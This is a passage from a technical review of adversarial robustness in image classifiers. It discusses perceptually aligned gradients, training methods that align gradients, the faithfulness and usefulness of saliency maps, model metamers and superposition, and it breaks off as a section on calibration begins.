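Most of this evidence comes from inspecting images by eye. Researchers either plot the gradient itself or follow it to change an image substantially, then check whether the result resembles the chosen class. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023) uses the second check and explains why the resemblance is hard to quantify: there are countless ways to make a picture of a cat look more like a dog, so there is no single correct gradient to compare with.

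Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, pointed out that the two checks concern different phenomena, even though researchers use one name for both. They also proposed a measure. Their reference was a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. From such a model one can calculate the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of an image's probability and gives the direction in which the image would become more typical of real images:

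$$\nabla_x \log p(x,\sigma)=\frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

Here D(x, σ) is the diffusion model's cleaned-up version of x, assuming noise of strength σ. For example, if the ear is sharper in the cleaned-up version than in x, the score is large around the ear.

Srinivas and colleagues compared this picture with the classifier's input gradient using LPIPS, a measure of image similarity. LPIPS feeds both pictures to a third network, AlexNet, and compares the activations they produce. Its scores tend to match people's judgements of which images look alike.

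This makes it possible to plot alignment against robustness and find where alignment peaks, which is hard to do by eye. The measure is still indirect, since Srinivas and colleagues did not ask people to rate the gradients. It depends on a diffusion model, AlexNet and a noise level that they chose in advance because it gave the best-looking scores.

### Alignment from noise and from small budgets

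Adversarial training is not the only way to obtain aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them with randomized smoothing, a defence that averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+z)\big]$$

The average changes gradually as x changes, and the smoothed classifier's decision provably stays the same under any perturbation below a certain ℓ2 length. Kaur and colleagues used a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet photographs with random noise added, so the training involved no adversarial examples. They started from randomly chosen photographs and followed the smoothed network's gradient towards randomly chosen classes, up to an ℓ2 distance of 40. The resulting images resembled the target classes, much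 as they did for an adversarially trained network.

With noise of σ = 1.00, the procedure tended to produce one coherent object, whereas with σ = 0.25 it scattered features of the class across the image. More noise also makes a smoothed network more robust and less accurate, so the most coherent pictures came from the most robust networks.

Two details complicate the comparison with adversarial training. Kaur and colleagues estimated each gradient by averaging over 20 noisy copies of the image, and Srinivas and colleagues note that such averaging produces sharper-looking gradients even in standard networks. Kaur and colleagues also got better-looking images by raising the raw score of the target class than by lowering the usual loss, so the results depend partly on which quantity is optimized. But according to a theorem in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*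 (2022), training on noisy images implicitly includes an objective that aligns gradients, which suggests that the training matters too.

Perceptual alignment also appears at training budgets too small to give much robustness by the usual standard. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained the same wide residual network, WRN-28-10, on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training at four ℓ∞ budgets and once without it. They measured robust accuracy with ten steps of PGD.

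| Training budget (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The standard network's gradients looked like noise, but those of the networks adversarially trained at each budget, including 1/255, followed the image. The network trained at 1/255 lost no clean accuracy but had almost no robustness at the usual test budget of 8/255. Sandoval-Segura concluded from this that aligned gradients do not guarantee robustness. That is true at 8/255, but the same network classified 34% of images correctly at 4/255, where the standard network failed almost completely. The experiment shows that a little robustness is enough for alignment, but it includes no network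 with aligned gradients and no robustness.

Larger budgets did not help when Aggarwal and colleagues measured how well 50-layer networks trained to recognize bird species could locate the bird in an image. They counted a box as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with the true one. The standard network succeeded on 60.37% of images, while networks trained at budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 succeeded on 77.93%, 74.55% and 69.93%. Classification accuracy fell from 81.12% for the standard network to 78.69% at the smallest budget and 70.02% at the largest.

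### The off-manifold explanation

Adversarial training, smoothing and small budgets have little in common except that each makes the network less sensitive to small changes. One possible explanation for why this makes gradients readable is that it keeps them close to the "image manifold", the set of realistic images. Kim and colleagues conjectured this for adversarial training, and *MAGIC* (2022), which synthesizes images with a classifier trained at a low budget, cites their conjecture. Srinivas and colleagues developed a similar idea into a theory.

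Almost all possible arrangements of pixel values look like static. Researchers picture the realistic images as a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all images, with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Making a dog's ear slightly longer in a photograph moves along this surface and gives another realistic photograph, while adding a little static moves off it. At any image x, one can therefore split a small change u into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it, u_off. The gradient is also a direction in the space of images, so one can split it in the same way.

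Srinivas and colleagues defined two ratios for a network's output f:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla^{\text{on}}f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

The ratio on the left compares the network's response to off-manifold noise with its response to noise in all directions, so a small value means the network is relatively robust off the manifold. The ratio on the right is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. When this share is small, the gradient points almost entirely towards other realistic images, so a person should be able to recognize something in it.

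Their equivalence theorem shows that the two ratios are equal when the noise is very small. Over a tiny distance, the network behaves like a linear function, so its output changes by the gradient multiplied by the noise. Noise with variance σ² in every direction produces an average squared change of σ² times the gradient's squared length. For off-manifold noise, only the off-manifold part of the gradient counts, so the average squared change is σ² times that part's squared length. Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ² and leaves the ratio on the right. For example, if the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 1 at right angles to it, both ratios are 1/10.

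The theorem covers only relative robustness. Making a network's output a thousand times steeper in every direction leaves both ratios unchanged, but much smaller changes to the image then have the same effect on the output. A network could therefore have gradients that lie on the manifold and still be easy to attack. The theorem also does not explain why robust training should make the ratios small.

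For that, Srinivas and colleagues began with an ideal classifier that knows exactly how common every image is in each class (the Bayes-optimal classifier). The gradient of its log-probability for class i is

$$\nabla\log p(i\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid i)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j)$$

Every term on the right lies along the manifold, so their combination does too. If the background is unrelated to the class, as when cats and dogs appear in the same variety of rooms and gardens, the background part of the gradient is the same for each class. The probabilities p(j | x) add up to one, so the sum subtracts exactly one copy of that part and cancels it. The ideal classifier's gradient then covers only the animal. If the background depends on the class, it doesn't cancel, and even an ideal classifier's gradient would include it.

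The usual penalties for sensitivity treat all directions alike, but Srinivas and colleagues argued that they have an uneven effect because of the classification loss. A network must respond to some changes along the manifold to tell a cat from a dog, so reducing its sensitivity in those directions makes it less accurate. It can lose its sensitivity to static without losing accuracy, because no training images differ only in static. Training therefore removes off-manifold sensitivity first. They proved a version of this for linear models but acknowledged that they had no rigorous proof for deep networks.

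They tested the prediction on 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different methods and strengths of regularization. The methods included adversarial training, training on noisy images and a direct penalty on the length of the gradient. To estimate the manifold, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it. The autoencoder gives 128 directions along the manifold at each image, out of 3,072 possible dimensions. They then measured how much each classifier's output changed after on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of the same size.

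With each method, they found three regimes as the strength increased:

- In the weak regime, networks are accurate but respond more to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. Their gradients look like noise.
- In the Bayes-aligned regime, the off-manifold response has fallen below the on-manifold response, which has hardly changed. Networks are still accurate, and similarity to the diffusion model's score reaches its peak.
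- In the excessive regime, the on-manifold response falls as well. Accuracy drops steeply, and the gradients become less like the score.

The pattern was similar on larger images. Across the ImageNet networks that Salman and colleagues trained at increasing budgets, similarity to the score rose gradually with robustness. Srinivas and colleagues also trained networks at excessive budgets on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and both accuracy and similarity declined.

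The agreement between different training methods is the best evidence for the theory, because it suggests that alignment does not depend on anything peculiar to PGD. To test the part about irrelevant features, Srinivas and colleagues placed the letter "A" next to each MNIST digit, so that they knew which pixels mattered for the label. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger. For photographs, the evidence depends on how well the autoencoder represents the manifold, and the diffusion model is only an approximation of the ideal classifier.

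### Training the gradients directly

In all these experiments researchers made a network robust and then looked at its gradients. Ganz and colleagues reversed the order. They trained classifiers to have aligned gradients, without showing them any adversarial examples, and then measured their robustness. Their loss was

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{C}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\,g(x,t)\big)\Big]$$

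The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. In the second, f_t is the network's score for class t and g(x, t) is a target picture for that score's gradient. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the target point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each training image has ten targets. For a photograph of a dog, the target for "horse" should show how to make the photograph look more like a horse.

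Nobody knows the correct targets, so Ganz and colleagues tried four approximations. Three subtracted the current image from a representative of the target class. The representative was one arbitrary training image used for the whole class, the average of all the class's images, or the image closest to the current one in a sample from the class. The fourth approximation used a diffusion model trained on the same dataset. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log p(t | x) is the score for images of class t minus the score for images in general, so they used the model to compute this difference at a medium noise level.

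The table shows their results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned to class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned to nearest images | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
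| Aligned to diffusion-derived targets | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Ganz and colleagues inspected the networks' gradients visually and found them aligned. Every kind of target raised robust accuracy from zero to over 40% at the ℓ2 budget. They tested with AutoAttack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain. The best targets came within about 5.4 points of ℓ2 adversarial training in robust accuracy, but they reduced clean accuracy by about 15 points, compared with 7 for adversarial training. At twice the ℓ2 budget, the diffusion-derived targets gave 30.43% robust accuracy, compared with 18.81% for ℓ2 adversarial training.

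Ganz and colleagues used a toy example to show how the method can work. They placed two classes of points in alternating clusters along a straight line in a plane. A small standard network separated the classes perfectly, but its decision boundary ran close to the line between clusters, and an attacker who moved points off the line reduced its accuracy to 0%. Training the gradient at each point to aim toward the nearest point of the other class, and so along the line, moved the boundary away from the line and raised accuracy under the same attack to 75.5%. The line corresponds to the manifold in Srinivas and colleagues' theory.

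The most favourable result came from a small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Training with diffusion-derived targets gave 85.75% clean accuracy and 61.02% robust accuracy at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 72.81% and 42.99% for ℓ2 adversarial training and 80.51% and 0.87% for standard training. Alignment thus improved clean accuracy as well, which Ganz and colleagues attributed to regularization, since a transformer is very flexible and CIFAR-10 is a small dataset for it. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, their method reached 65.96% robust accuracy, compared with 46.04% for ℓ2 adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 the two methods were about equal, at 29.25% and 30.51% respectively.

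Some of the comparisons with adversarial training make the new method look too good because the baselines are weak. The adversarially trained 18-layer network had 37.59% robust accuracy at 8/255, whereas other methods reach about 51% with the same type of network and no synthetic data. Ganz and colleagues also added their alignment term to TRADES and raised its robust accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78%, but the RobustBench entry for TRADES with the same architecture is 53.08%. The weak baselines do not affect the comparison with standard training, which is the relevant one for whether aligned gradients imply robustness.

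### Alignment or regularization

The added loss term makes networks more robust, raising robust accuracy from 0% to over 40%. Ganz and colleagues concluded that alignment was responsible. But the term also constrains the gradient in ways unrelated to human perception, and the results with crude targets suggest that these constraints may account for much of the effect. One arbitrary photograph of a horse is a poor guide to how a given dog should change to look like a horse, yet targets of this kind gave 46.63% robust accuracy. The nearest image in the class, which should be a better guide, gave 42.12%.

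The form of the crude targets offers one explanation. Suppose a network scores each class only by how close the image is to a fixed template, with closer images scoring higher. Its gradient then points from the image straight to the template, which is the target that Ganz and colleagues used for single images and class averages. Their loss therefore pushes the network towards comparing images with templates. This comparison depends on all the pixels together, so a small change to the image affects it only slightly. This would be true even if the template were a pattern that meant nothing to a person.

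Ganz and colleagues defended their interpretation by noting that they penalized only the gradient's direction, whereas earlier researchers had penalized its length, which is known to improve robustness. In practice, direction and length are hard to separate. If only a hundredth of a gradient's length lies along the target, removing everything else makes the gradient a hundred times shorter without changing the response in the target direction. Ganz and colleagues did not report the gradients' lengths before and after training.

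A control with meaningless targets would help settle the matter. One could train in the same way but give each class a fixed pattern of smooth random blobs, or use a photograph of a ship as the template for "horse". If robust accuracy stayed near 45%, resemblance to the class could not be the cause. Ganz and colleagues did not run such a control. Neither did Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who ran the closest later test, on ImageNet with Swin-B, but their experiments do help separate the explanations.

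One method in the paper penalized the length of the loss gradient on unaltered images and set no target for its direction. The table compares this method with the paper's other training methods, using AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 77.78% | 51.58% |
| Gradients aligned to image edges | 76.80% | 35.02% |
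| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.12% |

The penalty on gradient length achieved about nine-tenths of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. It also produced gradients that looked like the image and had the same correlation with edges as those from adversarial training (+0.57). This result and Srinivas and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 show that gradient penalties can produce aligned gradients, although Ganz and colleagues had written that earlier work on such penalties showed none. Regularization is therefore enough to cause both robustness and alignment, without either causing the other.

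Before this, *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) had reported that gradient penalties could compete with adversarial training, but other researchers had little success with them on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to ReLU, a common activation function with a sharp corner. A 50-layer residual network with ReLU reached only 6.82% robust accuracy under the penalty. Replacing ReLU with a similar but smooth function raised this to 30.00%, close to the 32.64% that the same network reached with adversarial training.

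In another of their experiments, which more closely resembles that of Ganz and colleagues, they trained the gradients of class scores to match a picture of the image's edges, without penalizing their length. This gave 35.02% robust accuracy, which they took as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But the edge picture is the same for every class, so it contains no information about how to make the image look more like a dog or a horse. The result therefore counts against the idea that gradients must show features of the class to make a network robust, although edges are still a meaningful target because they are a visible part of the image.

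When they aligned only the size of the gradient at each pixel to the edges, ignoring its sign, training succeeded but the network was not robust. The gradient's absolute values matched the edges, but it lacked smoothness because its sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel. A picture of the gradient's size can thus look readable even when the network is easy to attack.

The best remaining evidence that the content of the targets matters is that diffusion-derived targets outperform crude ones. In the vision transformer, robust accuracy was 61.02% with diffusion-derived targets and at most 15.47% with the others. But Ganz and colleagues chose the weight λ separately for each kind of target, using 3 for the diffusion-derived targets and 0.1 for the others in the transformer, and 1.5 and 0.2 in the 18-layer network. A larger weight means stronger regularization as well as closer alignment, which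 also confounds their finding that robustness rises with λ. Better targets may make a large weight possible without too much loss of accuracy, in which case their content does matter, but measuring how much would require a comparison at equal weights.

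## Whether readable gradients explain the model

Researchers often explain a classifier's decision by drawing an input gradient as a heat map, called a saliency map, in which brighter pixels supposedly mattered more. The claim that adversarial training improves these maps could mean three things. The maps may look more sensible, for example by showing the outline of a dog in the photo. They may be more faithful, meaning that they better mark the features the network actually uses. Or they may be more useful, meaning that they better help a person predict what the network will do or correct its mistakes. A map that always outlined the main object would look sensible, but it would not be faithful if the network recognized cows by the grass behind them.

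Comparing gradients with image edges or diffusion models only assesses how the gradient maps look. There is reasonable evidence that adversarial training also makes gradients more faithful, at least in some networks, but very little evidence on whether it makes them more useful.

### Ranking pixels and retraining

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones. An obvious way to check is to delete the high-ranked pixels and see whether the network's accuracy falls. But an image with most of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network might fail for that reason alone. Their test, DiffROAR, avoids this problem by training new networks on the masked images:

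1. Train a network and compute, for each image, the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to every pixel.
2. Rank the image's pixels by the size of the gradient.
3. Make two masked copies of the whole dataset. In one, keep only the top k% of each image's pixels and set the rest to zero. In the other, keep only the bottom k%.
4. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
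5. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients reveal more about the label than those with the largest.

Standard residual networks had negative scores on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever the masks kept less than 40% of the pixels, so their gradients were a worse guide than a random ranking. Small fully connected networks did better, scoring above zero on photographed house numbers and near zero on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Adversarially trained networks with the same architectures scored clearly higher on all four datasets, and their scores rose with the training budget. On house numbers, with 10% of the pixels kept, the adversarially trained networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher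 than the standard one.

DiffROAR measures whether the top-ranked pixels are informative to a new network, which is not quite the same as whether the original network used them. The mask itself may also reveal the label. Robust networks' gradients tend to follow edges, so the remaining pixels may trace the outline of a shoe, for example, and a new network could learn to recognize that outline even if the original network relied on something else.

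### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

To avoid this uncertainty, Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square crossed by diagonal lines, which is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

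Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and their answers almost never changed when Shah and colleagues blanked out the square. Both kinds of network therefore relied on the digit. The standard networks' gradients still highlighted the square as well as the digit, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. This result is the best evidence that adversarial training can make gradients more faithful, because it does not depend on retraining or on guesses about which pixels matter.

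Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard networks' gradients also marked places where the digit appeared in other images, an effect they called feature leakage. They tested this by always putting the digit at the top. The gradients then highlighted the digit and little of the square.

A gradient can be correct even when it shows leakage. A network that has learned to detect digits in two places may be sensitive to small changes in both, but this sensitivity does not show what determined the current answer.

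A simpler task shows how this happens. Each input is a list of ten numbers, all zero except one of the first five, which is +1 or −1 and gives the label. A classifier can get every example right by taking the sign of the sum of the first five numbers. Its gradient is then equally large at all five positions, wherever the nonzero number is. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have gradients of this kind even when it separates the classes by the largest possible margin, which is the kind of solution its training leads to. The standard networks they trained on this task behaved the same way. When they trained the same architecture against an attacker who could change each number by up to 0.35, the gradient highlighted only the position of the nonzero number.

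They left open how adversarial training prevents leakage, but simple arithmetic suggests an answer for this task. If the informative number is +1, the attacker can subtract 0.35 from all five numbers, which changes their sum from 1 to −0.75 and flips the answer. A robust network therefore has to ignore numbers no larger than 0.35 in magnitude and respond to those of at least 0.65, rather than just add all five. A slight change at an empty position then has no effect, so the gradient there is zero. Whether something similar happens in networks trained on photographs is unknown.

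A more recent comparison found smaller differences. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained standard and robust versions of the same networks and measured how quickly accuracy fell as they removed the highest-ranked pixels, without retraining. On their scale, where higher is more faithful, plain gradients scored 0.22 for the standard network and 0.21 for the robust one on Fashion MNIST, 0.20 and 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and 0.13 for both on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training helped more with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the real one. It raised the score from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but did not raise it on Fashion MNIST.

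These scores may understate the benefit, since a robust network could tolerate missing pixels better and so lose accuracy more slowly even if its map is faithful. Still, they suggest that the large differences in DiffROAR scores may not carry over to other tests.

### Changing the gradient without changing the predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made a more basic objection to gradients as explanations. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Suppose someone adds the same function of the image, g(x), to every score. The probability of class i becomes

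$$p_i=\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The added term cancels, so every probability stays the same for every possible image. But the gradient of each score changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g. Since g can be any smooth function, choosing it suitably can make the map show almost anything. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. After the alteration, heat maps based on the raw scores highlighted the upper left corner of the image whatever the class, while those based on the probabilities did not change.

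The argument also applies to robust networks, because adding g doesn't change their answers to attacked images either. A network could therefore keep all of its robustness and have completely unreadable logit gradients. Adversarial training tends to produce readable logit gradients, but robustness alone does not guarantee them.

The gradient of the loss avoids this problem because the loss depends only on the probabilities. But Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that loss gradients can also change greatly when the loss hardly does. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to the loss changes it by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 10.

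These examples prove that a map's appearance does not guarantee its faithfulness. They do not show that ordinary training produces such misleading maps, and Shah and colleagues got similar DiffROAR results with loss gradients. Researchers still need to test each network's gradients.

Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why gradients are ever readable if they could be arbitrary. If we treat the score for "dog" as a measure of how typical an image is of dog photographs, its gradient shows how to make the image more typical. If a network's scores happen to follow the real distribution of images, its gradients will look sensible, but they will show what dogs look like and not necessarily how the network distinguishes dogs from cats.

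An experiment on CIFAR-100 compared four 18-layer residual networks. One was trained to make its scores follow the distribution of real images more closely, one to make them follow it less closely, one with a penalty on the length of the gradient, and one in the standard way. When the pixels with each network's smallest gradients were replaced by the image's average colour, the network trained to follow the distribution more closely and the one with the gradient penalty kept the most accuracy. Their gradients were also the most readable.

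They then used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to remove from images shown to the standard network. The readable gradients from the two other networks were better than the standard network's own gradients at identifying pixels it could do without. This makes readable gradients useful for finding the unimportant parts of an image, but it casts doubt on the idea that a readable gradient explains the network it came from. A map that simply finds the object will do well on such a test for any network that recognizes the object.

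### Images that a network treats as equivalent

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used model metamers instead of saliency maps to test what networks respond to. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at some stage of a network. They made each one by adjusting random noise with gradient descent until its activations matched those for, say, a photograph of a dog. All later stages then respond nearly the same way, so the network gives both images the same label. They showed the metamers to about 20 people in each experiment, who chose one of 16 categories for each image.

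When Feather and colleagues generated metamers to match natural images' activations in the late stages of standard networks, most looked like noise, and people recognized them little better than chance. The networks were evidently insensitive to differences that matter a lot to people. Metamers from adversarially trained versions of two architectures, ResNet50 and AlexNet, were significantly easier to recognize. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect, so training on altered images was not enough by itself. Constraining standard networks' metamers to be smooth also made them more recognizable, but less so than adversarial training did. Even the robust networks' late-stage metamers were harder to recognize than natural images.

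The results were similar for networks that recognize spoken words. People picked the word they heard from a list of 793. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognize in most cases, and it helped more when the attacks altered a representation modelled on the output of the inner ear than when they altered the sound wave.

A network's degree of robustness did not reliably predict how recognizable its metamers were. Across 26 visual networks the correlation was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks it was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but the one with anti-aliasing filters had much more recognizable metamers. These filters prevent the distortion that occurs when a network shrinks an image without smoothing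 it first. Feather and colleagues concluded that something about adversarial training, and not robustness itself, makes metamers recognizable.

When shown one network's metamers, other networks recognized the same ones that people did. Each standard network seems to have blind spots that other networks don't share, and adversarial training removes some of them.

Compared with a few selected pictures, the metamer results are much stronger evidence that robust networks respond to things people can see. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because metamers show what information a stage of the network keeps, not which part of that information decides the label. A network could keep the shape of the cow and still classify the image by the grass. Feather and colleagues noted that a network that merely copied its input would pass the test perfectly.

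### Whether people can use the maps

Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from three matched networks, without telling them which network produced each map. One network had standard training, one was adversarially trained, and the third was adversarially trained with an added layer that smooths its internal activations. The table shows each network's average rating, from 1 to 5, and how often participants chose its map as the easiest to understand.

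| Network | Map gives enough information | I trust the classification | Easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarially trained, with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

People clearly preferred the robust networks' maps, although some complained that the unsmoothed maps missed parts of the object. But the participants only rated the maps and did not have to predict anything. The trust ratings are a particular reason for caution because people trusted the adversarially trained network more, even though it made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.5%, compared with 90.9% for the standard network. That trust may have been reasonable for the images they saw, but it would be a problem if clearer maps made people trust a less accurate network in general.

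User studies of saliency maps have often had disappointing results. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the maps helped people learn about some image features a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its outputs for new images. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and reported that recent findings had severely dampened the early optimism about them. It also found that automatic measures of map quality typically disagree with the results of user studies.

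How much saliency maps help people also depends on the type of image. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021), people predicted how an AI system would classify photographs, including some that were unaltered but unusually hard for such systems. Saliency maps helped most with the hard photographs. For ordinary photographs that the system classified correctly, the statistical model fitted to the answers implies that the maps made people's predictions worse, perhaps because they led people to expect mistakes the system did not make.

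Neither of these prediction experiments compared standard and adversarially trained networks. A simple, direct test would show people maps from one network of a matched pair, then ask them to predict that network's answers to new images, including some it gets wrong. If people who saw the robust network's maps predicted better, after allowing for the difference in accuracy, its maps would be more useful. Without such a test, there is no good reason to treat people's preference for robust networks' maps as evidence that they understand those networks better.

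### Superposition inside the network

Adversarial training might also make a network's internal workings easier to interpret. Researchers often assume that a network represents each feature of an image, such as a curved edge or a dog's ear, as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons, which researchers call superposition. This works because most features are absent from any one image, so they rarely interfere with each other. But it makes single neurons hard to interpret, since each may respond to several unrelated features.

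Superposition could also make a network easy to attack. Suppose that 50 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.2, so that one unit of any of them adds 0.2 to the network's reading of "dog". An attacker who adds only 0.1 units of each feature raises that reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, as much as a real dog would. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to attack rose with superposition in small artificial networks, but left open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

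In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) took this further using artificial networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. This setup let them measure superposition exactly. When features were rarer, the networks represented more of them and became more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability, and the average interference between features was about twice as high in a standard network as in a robust one.

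Nobody knows the true list of features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure for the 18-layer ImageNet networks that Salman and colleagues had trained at different budgets. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. With the same number of features per image, the autoencoders reconstructed the robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and could not think of another explanation. However, the robust networks' activations may vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to reconstruct however the features are arranged. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also points out that this measure differs from the one Gorton and Lewis used in the artificial networks.

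Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a less tidy result. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they counted the features that a network uses:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

Here p_i is feature i's share of the total activation. If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

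Adversarial training raised this measure on simple tasks with large networks, where robust networks used more features than standard ones, and lowered it on harder tasks or with small networks. Bereska and colleagues found this pattern with several architectures on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, and concluded that it contradicts the simple theory that superposition causes vulnerability. The pattern also means that adversarial training at fixed model size does not always reduce superposition. It does not necessarily contradict the measurements of Gorton and Lewis, since ImageNet is a hard task for an 18-layer network.

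Other work also suggests that superposition only partly explains adversarial vulnerability. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) showed that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but did not show that it is necessary. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had only two units for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, one for each class, the correlation fell to 0.16.

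In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network give up features that an attacker can easily disrupt. Elimadi used the same kind of artificial network as Gorton and Lewis, but made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity, while the standard networks dropped none at two of those levels.

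This fits Tsipras and colleagues' finding that a robust linear classifier ignores weakly informative pixels, but the set-up made the result very likely. A weak feature could not exceed 0.2, and the attacker's budget works out at around 1, so the attacker could erase or fake any weak feature. Real images probably do not divide so neatly into strong and weak features. Elimadi also left open whether reducing superposition in real networks would make them meaningfully easier to interpret, and none of these experiments tested interpretability with people.

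## Calibration, where studies of the same models disagree

An image classifier's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to the class it chose. The classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Calibration matters to anyone who accepts a classifier's confident answers and checks the rest by hand.

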